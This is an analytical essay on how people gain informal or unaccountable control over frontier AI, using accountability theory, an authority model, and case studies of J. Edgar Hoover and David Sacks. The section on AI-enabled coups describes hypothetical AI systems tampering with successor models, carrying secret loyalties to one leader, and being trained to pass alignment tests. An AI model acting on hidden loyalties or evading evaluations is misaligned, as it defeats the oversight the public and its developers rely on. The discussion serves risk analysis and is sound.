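# Informal and unaccountable positions as routes to controlling frontier AI

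## How someone can control an AI system without holding the office that controls it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Law, contracts and company rules give chief executives, boards of directors, ministers and heads of agencies the right to decide how these models behave, who may use them and what rules apply to them. This right is formal authority. Real authority is actual control over a decision, with or without the formal right to make it. The same person often has both, but a minister may sign whatever a trusted adviser drafts, and an engineer who can edit a model's instructions may change its answers before any manager hears of it.

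A position is informal when its influence comes from access, money, knowledge or trust rather than a defined power to decide. It is unaccountable when its holder does not have to explain decisions to anyone who can impose consequences. A position can be both, or only one. A president's unpaid adviser on AI holds an informal position because the adviser has no power to decide anything, but is accountable to the president, who can end the role at any time. A founder who runs an AI company and holds most of its shareholder votes has a formal position, with a title and a recognised right to decide. But if the founder can replace any director who objects, no one inside the company can hold the founder accountable.

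### Where control over an AI system sits

"Controlling AI" is too vague to investigate, so it helps to look for control points, which are the decisions or resources that determine what an AI system does or who can use it. One is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, so anyone who has them has the model. Another is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company gives the model before any user's message.

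| Control point | What it settles | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training goals | The behaviour that training encourages | Senior staff who write the rules for the model, and the team that trains the model to follow them |
| Model weights | Who can copy, run or alter the model | Research and security staff, and executives who can order access |
| System prompt | How the model behaves in a particular product | Engineers at the company that runs the product |
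| Computing power | How large a model a company can train, and how many copies it can run | Chip makers and cloud companies; inside the AI company, executives who divide it among teams |
| Test results | What anyone knows about the model's abilities and faults | The company's own safety staff, outside auditors, government testing centres |
| Access | Which people get which version of the model | The company, and governments that buy or restrict its use |
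| Release | When the model goes out, and in what form | The chief executive, sometimes with a board or a government |

The right-hand column is only a rough guide, because companies differ and say little about their internal arrangements. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, said he thought the staff best placed to change whom a model serves were those who do post-training, the late stage of training that gives a model its personality and goals. Alignment staff, who check that a model behaves as intended, would then run the tests that might catch the change. But if the post-training team can read the alignment team's code, Davidson said, it can train the model to pass those tests. A person at one control point can thus gain some control over another. Both Davidson and his interviewer said they did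 not know exactly how the companies organise this work.

Some control points lie outside the AI companies. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A supplier in that position is a gatekeeper, meaning a person or body whose cooperation others need to reach or change a control point. Gatekeepers can delay a delivery, refuse a contract or attach conditions to it, even if they never touch a model. These market shares show that a firm could exert influence, but not whether it has tried.

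### What it takes to hold someone accountable

People also use "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to test, in his case on the institutions of the European Union. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body the actor answers to. The actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

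Bovens's last condition requires only that consequences be possible, so a minister whom parliament could force out is accountable even in a year when parliament is content. Consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish anyone, but parliament can act on what the ombudsman finds.

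Publishing information does not by itself meet the definition of accountability. Bovens calls transparency an important precondition, but it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. An AI company that posts a safety report on its website has been open, but it has not been held to account if nobody can question the people who wrote the report and act on their answers. Consulting interested parties before a decision does not qualify either, because accountability in this sense concerns past conduct.

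The adviser and the founder are each accountable to some people but not to others. The adviser answers to the president, who can ask anything and end the arrangement, but the legislature may have no right to summon the adviser. The founder escapes the board but still faces judges and regulators. Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum: political bodies, courts, administrative inspectors and auditors, professional associations, and the wider public with its interest groups. Hardly anyone escapes all of them, so the practical question is whether a person escapes the one with the knowledge and power to stop a particular decision. Even the right to dismiss the adviser may achieve little if the only person who holds it shares the adviser's aims and never asks questions.

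Forums also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people handle a policy that outsiders struggle to find out who contributed what. A forum can blame the organisation as a whole, its most senior official, or every member equally. It can also judge each person by their actual contribution instead of their formal position, which Bovens considers morally far more adequate. Only this last approach would reliably reach an informal adviser, but it requires evidence of who did what, and a private conversation may leave none.

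### How a subordinate comes to decide

Bovens's definition helps establish whether someone must answer for a decision, but not who really made it. The standard starting point for identifying who made it is the economic model in Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In that model, differences in what people know explain how a person with no right to decide can end up deciding anyway.

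Their model has a superior, here called the minister, who has formal authority and can always overrule, and a subordinate, here called the adviser, who looks into possible projects and makes a proposal. At first neither knows which projects are good. Each puts some effort into finding out, and the minister succeeds with probability E and the adviser with probability e. Some projects would be so bad for either of them that a person who has learned nothing would rather do nothing than guess.

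Three things can then happen. If the minister learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the adviser says. If she does not and the adviser does, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because she has nothing better to go on. If neither learns anything, nothing happens. The adviser therefore decides with probability

(1 − E)e.

Suppose the minister is busy and the question is technical, so E = 0.2, while the adviser works on little else, so e = 0.9. The adviser then decides (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 72% of the time and the minister 20%, even though she keeps all her formal rights. In the remaining 8% of cases, no project goes ahead.

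This result depends on an assumption about shared interests. Write B for the minister's gain from her own favourite project, and αB for her expected gain from the adviser's favourite. Her expected return is then

EB + (1 − E)eαB, less the cost of her own effort.

Aghion and Tirole assume that α is greater than zero and at most one. This means that the adviser's favourite project is on average worth something to the minister, so approving it is better than doing nothing. They also show that this reasoning stops applying if some of the projects an adviser might favour would harm her. An ignorant minister can then refuse to sign until the adviser provides facts she can check that rule out the harmful projects, so her formal authority has some value even when she knows very little.

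α also helps to separate an adviser's authority from his effect on the outcome. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that both people prefer the same one. If α is 0.75, the adviser still decides 72% of the time, but in three-quarters of those cases a well-informed minister would have chosen the same project. The adviser therefore changes the outcome in 18% of cases (0.72 × 0.25). This leaves three separate claims: that a person could influence a decision, that the person tried to, and that the decision would otherwise have gone differently. Access and expertise are evidence for the first claim only. Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure outcomes one favours, including when others resist, so an adviser who always agrees with the minister has not demonstrated power.

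If the minister raised E to 0.6 by supervising more closely, and the adviser's effort stayed the same, his share of decisions would halve, to 36%. In the model, however, closer supervision reduces his effort, because learning the facts benefits him mainly when she has not learned them. A superior may therefore sensibly accept some loss of control to get a subordinate who finds things out.

Real authority shifts to subordinates when their superior is overloaded or must decide quickly, because the superior then checks less. Aghion and Tirole argue that having several superiors can reduce a subordinate's authority, because one of them may veto the proposal, or increase it, because the subordinate may play them off against each other. AI policy is likely to create all these conditions, since the subject is technical, new models arrive within months of the last, and several agencies may have a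 say.

Evidence of real authority is harder to find. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule a subordinate, while allowing for proposals the subordinate never made because refusal was certain. Another method is to see whom people try to influence. Someone whom company executives visit before they visit the minister probably has real authority, whatever their official position. The model also doesn't cover a person who acts without making a proposal, such as an engineer who changes a system prompt without asking. That person's control comes from technical access, and even a better-informed superior might discover the change only afterwards.

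### Why AI may raise the stakes

People with real authority have always needed others to carry out their decisions. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse an order, delay it or talk to a journalist. Davidson, with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argued in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could weaken this check in three ways.

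The first is a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader. In one scenario, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system later carries out orders that a human engineer might have refused, including one to tamper with the next generation of AI.

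That tampering could produce a secret loyalty, which is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. For example, a chief executive could tell obedient AI systems to build the loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to theirs, and an army could eventually buy one of these systems. No other human would need to know about the loyalty. In April 2025, Forethought judged that doing this to a prominent model unnoticed would still be very difficult because it took a great deal of technical work, but it expected the automation of AI research to remove that obstacle. Auditing experiments have begun to measure how well outsiders can find a hidden objective.

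The third route is exclusive access. Companies already use some models internally for months before releasing them to the public. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to restrict access further, but a chief executive could cite productivity to demand an unrestricted and unmonitored version, and a head of state could cite national security. Once AI systems do the research, even the company's own researchers may lose access. One route can also make another easier, since a leader with sole access to a highly capable AI researcher would be in a good position to make AI systems loyal to them in a way nobody else can detect.

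This argument is a forecast that depends on AI becoming far more capable than the systems of early 2025. The first two routes also depend on governments and armies coming to rely on such AI. Davidson told AXRP that he would put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He reached it by assuming two uncertain steps at roughly 40% each, which would give 16%, and then wondered whether he should go higher because companies and governments offer separate routes. He also raised a serious technical objection to the company route, which is that armed forces would run on hundreds of different specialised AI systems, and one company's model might never gain control of all of them. 80,000 Hours adds that commercial competition could keep equally capable AI in many hands, and reports that the experts it consulted disagree about which route to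 concentrated power matters most.

Forethought names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists politicians and the chief executives of AI companies as examples of those with the most power over the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans. *AI Integrity* (2026), on hidden tampering with AI models, says that executive insiders "warrant particular scrutiny". All of these people hold formal offices, which counts against treating advisers, funders and other informal figures as the main danger.

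The ranking is not a reason to worry less about unaccountable positions. Davidson's objection is that few effective checks bind the chief executives of AI companies in practice. The law may not help much either. *AI Integrity* describes the main US anti-hacking statute as untested against employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately have. Some proposed legal remedies would attach duties to influence itself. The ranking is also a judgement about who could seize a country, made without any record of AI-enabled coups to draw on. Someone with no office might influence a testing rule or a chip deal without coming close to a coup.

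### Five questions to ask of a case

Five narrower questions make it easier to establish whether a particular person in fact controls AI from outside the usual offices, or from inside an office that nobody checks.

1. Which control point did the person reach? Someone who can delay a chip delivery and someone who can rewrite a system prompt have very different kinds of power, and "close to the company" is not a control point.
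2. How did the person gain the position? Appointment, money, expertise, friendship and founding a company all work, and each suggests what it would take to lose the position again.
3. Which check did it escape? There may have been no duty to explain, no forum with the right to ask, or no consequences that anyone could impose.
4. What exposed it? Lawsuits, leaks, inquiries and visible blunders bring influence to light, which means that the known cases lean towards people who quarrelled, slipped up or left a paper trail.
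5. What limited it? A rival, a judge, a nervous investor or a staff threatening to resign can stop a person whom no formal rule restrains, although none of them has a duty to do so.

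## J. Edgar Hoover: a security chief whom presidents did not remove

J. Edgar Hoover led the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the US agency for federal crime and domestic security, and its smaller predecessor from 10 May 1924 until he died on 2 May 1972. He served under eight presidents, and none of them had him dismissed, though any of them could have. Unlike an informal adviser, he held a recognised office and had a recognised superior, the attorney general, who heads the Justice Department and at that time appointed the director. A 1968 law first gave the Senate a vote on the appointment, but only for Hoover's successors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director Nominations, 1973-2017* (2018).

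Most of the evidence about Hoover's tenure comes from a Senate committee that Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, chaired in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) examines how the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency, Army intelligence and the Internal Revenue Service collected information about Americans, whom they gave it to, and how they used it to disrupt people's lives and politics. The committee took sworn testimony and read thousands of internal documents. The FBI dismissed its findings as "editorialized", according to HeinOnline (2026), a legal research library. That objection is hard to sustain for the central facts, because Hoover's staff wrote almost everything down and many of those facts come from the FBI's own memoranda.

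### What the FBI did

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was a series of secret FBI operations that began in 1956 against the Communist Party. It later targeted the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, black nationalists, and the student and anti-war New Left. The Church Committee's staff report *COINTELPRO* (1976) calls the name a misnomer because the operations were domestic covert action, and lists "maintaining the existing social and political order" among their purposes.

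FBI agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. They falsely labelled members of violent groups as informers, which exposed them to attack. In 1969 headquarters authorised its Chicago office to tell a street gang's leader by letter that the Black Panthers had "a hit out for you", hoping he would retaliate. From late 1963 the FBI also ran a campaign to destroy Martin Luther King Jr. as a civil rights leader. It hid microphones in his hotel rooms and posted him a recording with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself.

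The FBI's attempts are easier to show than their effects. One field office reported that its letter to an activist's husband "contributed very strongly" to the end of the marriage, but field offices had an incentive to report success to headquarters. The Church Committee accepted that it was sometimes difficult to prove that the FBI had caused a target's misfortunes. King remained a national leader until his assassination in 1968. The wider effort produced little as security work. The FBI handled more than 500,000 "subversive" investigative matters between 1960 and 1974, yet prosecutors had brought no case since 1957 under the main laws against planning or advocating the government's overthrow.

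### How Hoover kept his post

The Church Committee opened its 1975 hearings on the FBI with a warning from Francis Biddle, attorney general in the 1940s, about the Bureau's "10 million personal files". A general index of names made them easy to search. A White House aide could ask for a "name check" on someone, and the FBI would send whatever it held on that person without investigating whether it was true. The White House could therefore receive an old rumour in an FBI document.

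Hoover also sent material that nobody had requested. The Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* lists the advance text of a labour leader's speech, notes on an entertainer, and a summary of the file on a playwright who had satirised President Johnson. Biddle admitted in his memoirs that he had enjoyed Hoover's stories about other cabinet members. Anyone who received such stories could guess that Hoover had some about them too, so his files could compromise politicians without any threat from him. Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, said in 1971 that "the fear of surveillance" could do this as effectively as surveillance itself.

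FBI agents worked outside the ordinary civil service, so Hoover had unusual freedom to hire, promote, transfer and dismiss them. The Church Committee compared the resulting organization to a smoothly functioning military structure. Hoover's influence also reached the people meant to supervise him. Two former FBI officials ran the Justice Department's Internal Security Division from 1959 to 1970, under five attorneys general and four presidents. In one case the division told the FBI that there was insufficient evidence that a group had broken any law. The FBI kept investigating, and two years later the department approved its request to continue, although little had changed.

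**His reputation.** Nicholas Katzenbach, attorney general in the mid-1960s, told the committee that Hoover was "uniquely successful in having it both ways". Hoover avoided public criticism because a nominal superior took responsibility for his work, and his popularity protected him from that superior. Whenever political appointees sought more control, he could also reply, with good reason, that the Bureau had to stay free of politics. Congress was also reluctant to challenge him. According to the FBI's own record, the chairman of a Senate subcommittee investigating electronic surveillance promised an FBI delegation in 1966 that he would not embarrass the Bureau, and agreed not to call its witnesses.

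Hoover was useful to presidents because the FBI collected information on their critics and opponents. From Franklin Roosevelt's time, he and several presidents dealt with each other directly, bypassing the attorney general. Roosevelt had the FBI file the names of people who sent him critical telegrams. In the last days of the 1964 election, Johnson's White House asked the FBI to search its files for the names of everyone in the Senate office of his opponent, Barry Goldwater. Under Richard Nixon, an FBI wiretap revealed that a former defense secretary planned an article attacking the president's Vietnam policy, and a White House aide wrote that they could now "counteract" it.

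The clearest claim that such help changed an outcome concerns a law on sugar imports. In the early 1960s Robert Kennedy, then attorney general, authorised wiretaps on people lobbying over the law, and the FBI later judged that the wiretaps had "contributed heavily" to the administration's success in passing it. This is weak evidence, because the FBI was assessing its own work. Hoover helped both parties, but he could also refuse. He sent a special squad to the 1964 Democratic convention for Johnson, but refused to send one for Vice President Humphrey in 1968.

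Federal law required Hoover to retire when he turned 70 in January 1965, but in May 1964 Johnson signed an executive order that exempted him indefinitely. Johnson and his successors kept their formal power over Hoover, since they could revoke the exemption at any time. But his departure was no longer automatic, so a president who wanted him gone had to order it and take the blame.

### Why his superiors did not stop him

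Hoover was accountable in Bovens's sense throughout his 48 years in charge, since his superiors could always have acted against him. His case suggests also asking what they stood to lose by doing so. A president who dismissed Hoover would have had to fight a popular man and give up a useful service, without being sure what Hoover knew.

His superiors also made little effort to find out what he was doing. Robert Kennedy authorised wiretaps on King in October 1963 and asked for an evaluation after 60 days. The FBI never sent one, and he did not complain. His brother, the president, was assassinated a month after the tap began, which may explain some of his silence. Until 1965 the FBI could plant microphones in national security cases without telling the attorney general. As late as 1972, the attorney general said he did not know whether the FBI had guidelines for domestic intelligence.

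Hoover took advantage of this by disclosing only part of what the FBI was doing. In 1958 he told President Eisenhower and his attorney general that the FBI had a programme to "promote disruption" among communists, and there is no record of a reply. In 1961 he gave the incoming Kennedy administration one paragraph about it in a five-page letter. He gave Ramsey Clark, Johnson's attorney general, a few phrases in a ten-page memorandum on the Klan, and Clark later said he did not recall reading them. The Church Committee found no case in which the FBI clearly told an attorney general what COINTELPRO involved and asked for approval. Katzenbach said Hoover was satisfied if any attorney general had ever written something Hoover could read as permission. Such permission never expired, so each new administration inherited programmes it had not examined.

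Although Hoover deceived his superiors, they also knew some of what the FBI was doing. He told a House appropriations subcommittee about the bureau's disruptive tactics year after year, apparently in more detail than he gave the Justice Department, and no one on the subcommittee criticized them. In 1964, reporters told officials that the FBI was offering the press damaging material on King. Katzenbach and a colleague told Johnson, who promised to contact Hoover, but they never learned whether he did.

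The FBI also controlled the evidence that outside inquiries needed. When the Justice Department investigated COINTELPRO in 1974, it agreed to work from summaries that the FBI had written. The summary of the Chicago letter left out the supposed "hit". Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported that it could not be sure its findings were complete because the attorney general had denied it proper access to FBI investigative files.

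COINTELPRO ended because it was exposed. In March 1971, activists calling themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI took files from a Bureau office and released them. The FBI closed the programme on 27 April, after press reports, but Hoover remained director for another year.

### Did he blackmail presidents?

The surviving documents show that Hoover collected damaging information about politicians, circulated it and offered it to the press, and that the FBI sent King the tape. They contain no demand that a president keep Hoover in his job, although a popular explanation for his survival in office is that he blackmailed the presidents he served.

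Some documents support more than one reading. Hoover once told Robert Kennedy that a group planned to publish allegations about the president's personal life. He may have passed on the warning out of loyalty, or because he wanted the Kennedys to remember how much he knew.

Stronger claims tend to rest on later recollections. In 1971 Robert Mardian, an assistant attorney general, worked with the senior FBI official William Sullivan to move records of Nixon's wiretaps on officials and journalists from the Bureau to the White House. The transfer is well documented, but the motive is less so. Mardian said Sullivan had warned him that Hoover might use the records against Nixon, but Sullivan was by then quarrelling with Hoover. A White House recording from 1971 is better evidence of fear. In it, Nixon worried about what Hoover might do if forced out. The recording shows that Nixon expected retaliation,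 but it does not establish that Hoover had threatened any.

Historians disagree about how far fear explains why presidents kept Hoover. Anthony Summers, who relied heavily on interviews, put blackmail near the centre of his 1993 biography. Kenneth Ackerman, another biographer, calls it a myth that secret files kept presidents from firing Hoover. Beverly Gage's 2022 biography gives more weight to his popularity and to the politicians who wanted what he offered. The record of favours and unused powers fits Gage's account better, though the files cannot settle the matter. On the day Hoover died, the acting attorney general, Richard Kleindienst, ordered the director's offices locked, according to Kevin Tiernan's memorandum on a 1975 House hearing about the files. But Hoover's secretary, Helen Gandy, spent weeks destroying his "Personal File". She said it held only private papers, which nobody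 can now verify.

Hoover's independence was also useful once, when he obstructed an abuse of power by Nixon, who could not easily push him aside. By 1970 Hoover had grown more cautious about intrusive surveillance, which the White House aide Tom Huston wanted to expand. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports* describe Sullivan encouraging Huston to help remove "Hoover's restraints". Nixon approved Huston's plan, which included illegal mail opening, but withdrew his approval five days later, after Hoover objected.

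### The ten-year term

In 1976, Congress limited each FBI director to a single ten-year term. That is longer than the eight years a president can normally serve, so a director who completed it would work for more than one president. Lawfare's *Why Did Congress Set a Ten Year Term for the FBI Director* (2024) describes the aim as avoiding both an "imperial" director like Hoover and political interference like Nixon's. L. Patrick Gray, whom Nixon made acting director after Hoover's death, had given the White House daily briefings on the FBI's Watergate investigation and destroyed documents relevant to it.

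In May 2011, President Obama asked Congress for what the Senate Judiciary Committee called a "limited exception" to the ten-year limit for Robert Mueller, whose term was ending. Congress passed a special law, and the Senate confirmed Mueller for two more years by 100 votes to 0. Obama therefore needed both houses of Congress for a fixed extension, whereas Johnson had kept Hoover on with a signature and no end date. Mueller left when the two years were up.

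The law has been much less effective at protecting directors from presidents. The Congressional Research Service points out that the law places no conditions on dismissing a director.

| Director | Years in office | How the tenure ended |
|---|---|---|
| William Webster | 9.2 (1978–1987) | Moved to lead the CIA |
| William Sessions | 5.7 (1987–1993) | President Clinton removed him |
| Louis Freeh | 7.8 (1993–2001) | Resigned |
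| Robert Mueller | 12.0 (2001–2013) | Completed his term and the extension |
| James Comey | 3.7 (2013–2017) | President Trump removed him |
| Christopher Wray | 7.5 (2017–2025) | Resigned after Trump chose a replacement |

Of these six, only Mueller completed ten years. Clinton dismissed Sessions, citing a Justice Department report on the director's conduct, though Senator Orrin Hatch called the reasons vague. Trump dismissed Comey while the FBI was investigating Russian interference in the election Trump had won. Legally, the two removals were the same, because a president needs no particular reason to dismiss a director. A term limit would have ended Hoover's tenure in the 1930s, but it would not have stopped Nixon from replacing a director who refused to help him.

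### How far the comparison with AI goes

The closest parallel to Hoover in AI would be a person who controls a company's usage logs, the records of what people typed and what the model answered. This is an inference from Hoover's case, not evidence about anyone now working in AI. The logs could reveal medical worries, legal trouble and half-formed political plans, and software could search them far faster than Hoover's clerks searched their index. If officials used the same system, the person controlling the logs would also know what they had asked for, much as Hoover knew which favours presidents had requested. If only that person's staff could retrieve the records, an investigator might have to rely on their summaries, as the Justice Department did in 1974.

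Someone who controls access to a restricted model, whether at a company or among the intelligence officials now involved in AI testing, would also resemble Hoover, because their power would come from a service that leaders want and cannot easily get elsewhere. A head of government who depended on that service might be slow to ask how it worked or who else was using it.

Hoover's position differs greatly from that of a log custodian. Hoover commanded agents who could follow people, bug their rooms and arrest them, and he had decades to build a public following. A log custodian may be an engineer whom few people have heard of and whom a manager can dismiss the same day. A company can also delete logs on a schedule, encrypt them, or require two people to approve each search. Rival companies may offer a similar model. None of these limits is automatic, though, and a chief executive who controlled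 both the logs and the staff who guard them could remove several at once.

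## David Sacks: advising the US president on AI with and without a government post

David Sacks is a venture capitalist who was chief operating officer of PayPal in its early days and later co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. He raised money for Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, and in December 2024 Trump named him "White House A.I. & Crypto Czar". "Czar" is Washington slang for someone who coordinates policy across agencies, and the title carries no legal powers. The post was advisory and did not need Senate confirmation (McKenzie, 2024, *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'*). Senators therefore held no hearing where they could have questioned Sacks about his investments.

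Sacks still had considerable influence. He and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the US government. In March 2026 Sacks presented the administration's proposals for a national AI law. His position was informal because Trump could have rejected either document.

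### Counting to 130 days

Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary federal official who may keep outside work. The law limits such officials to 130 days of service in any 365-day period. Congress created the status so that the government could bring in experts for short periods, and gave them looser ethics rules because they would not stay long. Regular federal employees may not take private pay for their government work, but Sacks could remain a partner at Craft Ventures and continue to be paid by the firm.

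Under guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees federal ethics rules, a day counts if the government pays the employee for it or if the employee does more than trivial work. In a letter published in September 2025, Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks for a list of the days he had worked (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). They calculated that someone who had worked every business day since the inauguration would have reached the limit on 25 July. Craft had said that Sacks split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted only the days on which he did the job, but no total was public.

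Sacks stepped down on 26 March 2026, saying that his time had run out. The Revolving Door Project's figures put his tenure at 292 business days, so he could have stayed within the 130-day limit by working a little over two days a week. That is plausible for someone who divided his time between two cities, but light for someone responsible for policy on two industries. The Revolving Door Project adds that special government employees largely count their own days and that no mechanism exists to remove those who overstay. The lawmakers who wrote to Sacks were in the minority in Congress, so they had no power to compel him to answer.

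### The waivers

A criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, forbids federal employees, including temporary ones, from taking part in government matters that would affect their own finances. The official who appoints an employee can waive the ban by deciding in writing that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's work. In Sacks's case, the White House, which had recruited him, was responsible for this decision.

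An ethics waiver dated 5 March 2025 allowed Sacks to work on "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. In federal ethics law, that phrase covers matters that affect a whole class of companies, such as a new regulation, but not a contract or lawsuit involving one named company. So Sacks could help write the rules for cryptocurrency, but he would have needed separate permission to work on a contract for a firm he partly owned.

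The waiver memo also stated that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of digital-asset investments, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks (The Daily Hodl, 2025). He had begun selling his stakes in about 90 venture capital funds as well, in case they invested in the digital-asset industry. His former holdings included Bitcoin and shares in the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood, according to Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. Craft kept some crypto-linked fund investments.

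Another waiver covered AI. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Sacks sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but that he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" because she saw no rigorous or objective analysis in them. The figure of 400 is hard to interpret because "ties to AI" could describe most young software companies and the count doesn't measure how much the investments are worth.

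Outsiders had trouble checking even the facts in the waivers. In a May 2025 letter to the Office of Government Ethics, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren complained that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public. The office was also in a weak position to object, because Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director a month before the crypto waiver.

In late 2025 the New York Times concluded that Sacks had "positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role. Sacks denied this. He said that his divestments had cost him a significant part of his wealth and that the ethics office considered him free of conflicts (Shontell, 2025, *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*). A waiver lets an official lawfully work on a matter despite a financial interest, but it does not remove the interest. Shontell, who defended Sacks, accepted that Sacks and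 his Silicon Valley friends would naturally benefit if he did the job well. None of this shows that he changed a particular policy to make money.

### From the White House to an advisory council

In December 2024 Trump had also chosen Sacks to lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), but the White House did not announce the council's first members until 25 March 2026, the day before Sacks left his post. He became co-chair with Kratsios. The Daily Signal reported that other members included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen.

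The council can study a subject and make recommendations to the president, but it cannot issue rules, spend public money on programmes or give orders to agencies. Sacks said the new role would let him advise on other technologies as well as AI, according to Reuters' *White House AI czar Sacks to step down, moves to advisory role*. The Revolving Door Project argued that the change formalised his influence instead of ending it.

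The ethics rules for a council member depend on the member's legal status. People who join a federal advisory committee to give their own expert judgement are usually special government employees. Section 208 covers them, though the government can waive it by certifying that its need for their services outweighs the potential conflict of interest. They usually file financial disclosures that the public cannot see. People who join to represent an industry or another outside group are not government employees, so section 208 does not apply to them.

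Federal law also generally requires advisory committees to announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep minutes. These rules are meant to let outsiders see what advice the government receives and who gives it. They apply to the committee's work, but not to a private phone call between one of its chairs and the president.

### A signing ceremony and a phone call

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company limited access to a small group of trusted partners. White House officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduced the leaked draft. It would have created a voluntary system for AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models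 for up to 90 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get a model well before the public does, though press reports often described the period as 90 days before public release.

The fullest early account of what happened next was Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). A Washington Post report, *Silicon override* (2026), added details of the briefings and later calls. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), gave the timing of the invitations and the cancellation. No account gives the exact time of Sacks's call.

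| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the week of 18 May | Officials brief Sacks on the order. He tells them he can live with it but wants a shorter review window. |
| Tuesday 19 May | Industry officials receive a summary of the order. Some in the industry want to cut the window to 14 days. |
| Wednesday 20 May | The White House invites the leaders of five companies to a signing the next afternoon. That night Sacks begins to raise concerns, and officials are still debating the order. |
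| Thursday 21 May, morning | Sacks calls Trump without telling White House staff. Trump tells reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. |
| About three hours before the ceremony | The White House cancels it. Some executives are already flying to Washington. |
| Thursday afternoon | By one account, Trump speaks to Musk and Zuckerberg and then tells his staff that the order cannot go forward. |

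Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down in the race with China, and that a voluntary system could become compulsory in practice. He also feared delays to minor updates and abuse by a future president. Officials who had worked on the draft replied that minor updates would not have to wait and that the order would not bind a future president. The second point only partly answers Sacks, because a future president who wanted compulsory reviews could extend a working system more easily than build one.

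### Why Trump changed course

All the accounts of Sacks's role rely on anonymous sources. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks had called the president "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". The official may have wanted to blame Sacks, because the cancellation embarrassed the staff who had arranged the ceremony. But two other people told Politico that Sacks had raised objections with Trump, and the Post's sources also described his arguments to the president, so the evidence that he tried to stop or change the order is fairly strong. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

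The evidence that Musk and Zuckerberg helped persuade Trump not to sign is much weaker. *Silicon override* named them among the people whose calls had swayed him, but one of its sources placed those calls on Thursday afternoon, after he had announced his decision. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* put all three men's conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk, who had held a temporary government role in 2025, called the Post's account false and wrote that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* Both men had an interest in denying it, but that Post source supports their timing. The calls might still have hardened Trump's decision even if they didn't cause it.

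Trump may not have needed much persuading. A source told Axios that the delay was mainly because he "just hates regulation". Four people told Politico that the absence of several chief executives also played a part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all planned to send less senior people, which would have made the photograph less impressive. Publicly, Trump said he delayed because he did not want to endanger the US lead over China. That was one of Sacks's arguments, but the administration often said the same, and the draft itself began with a passage about American leadership in AI.

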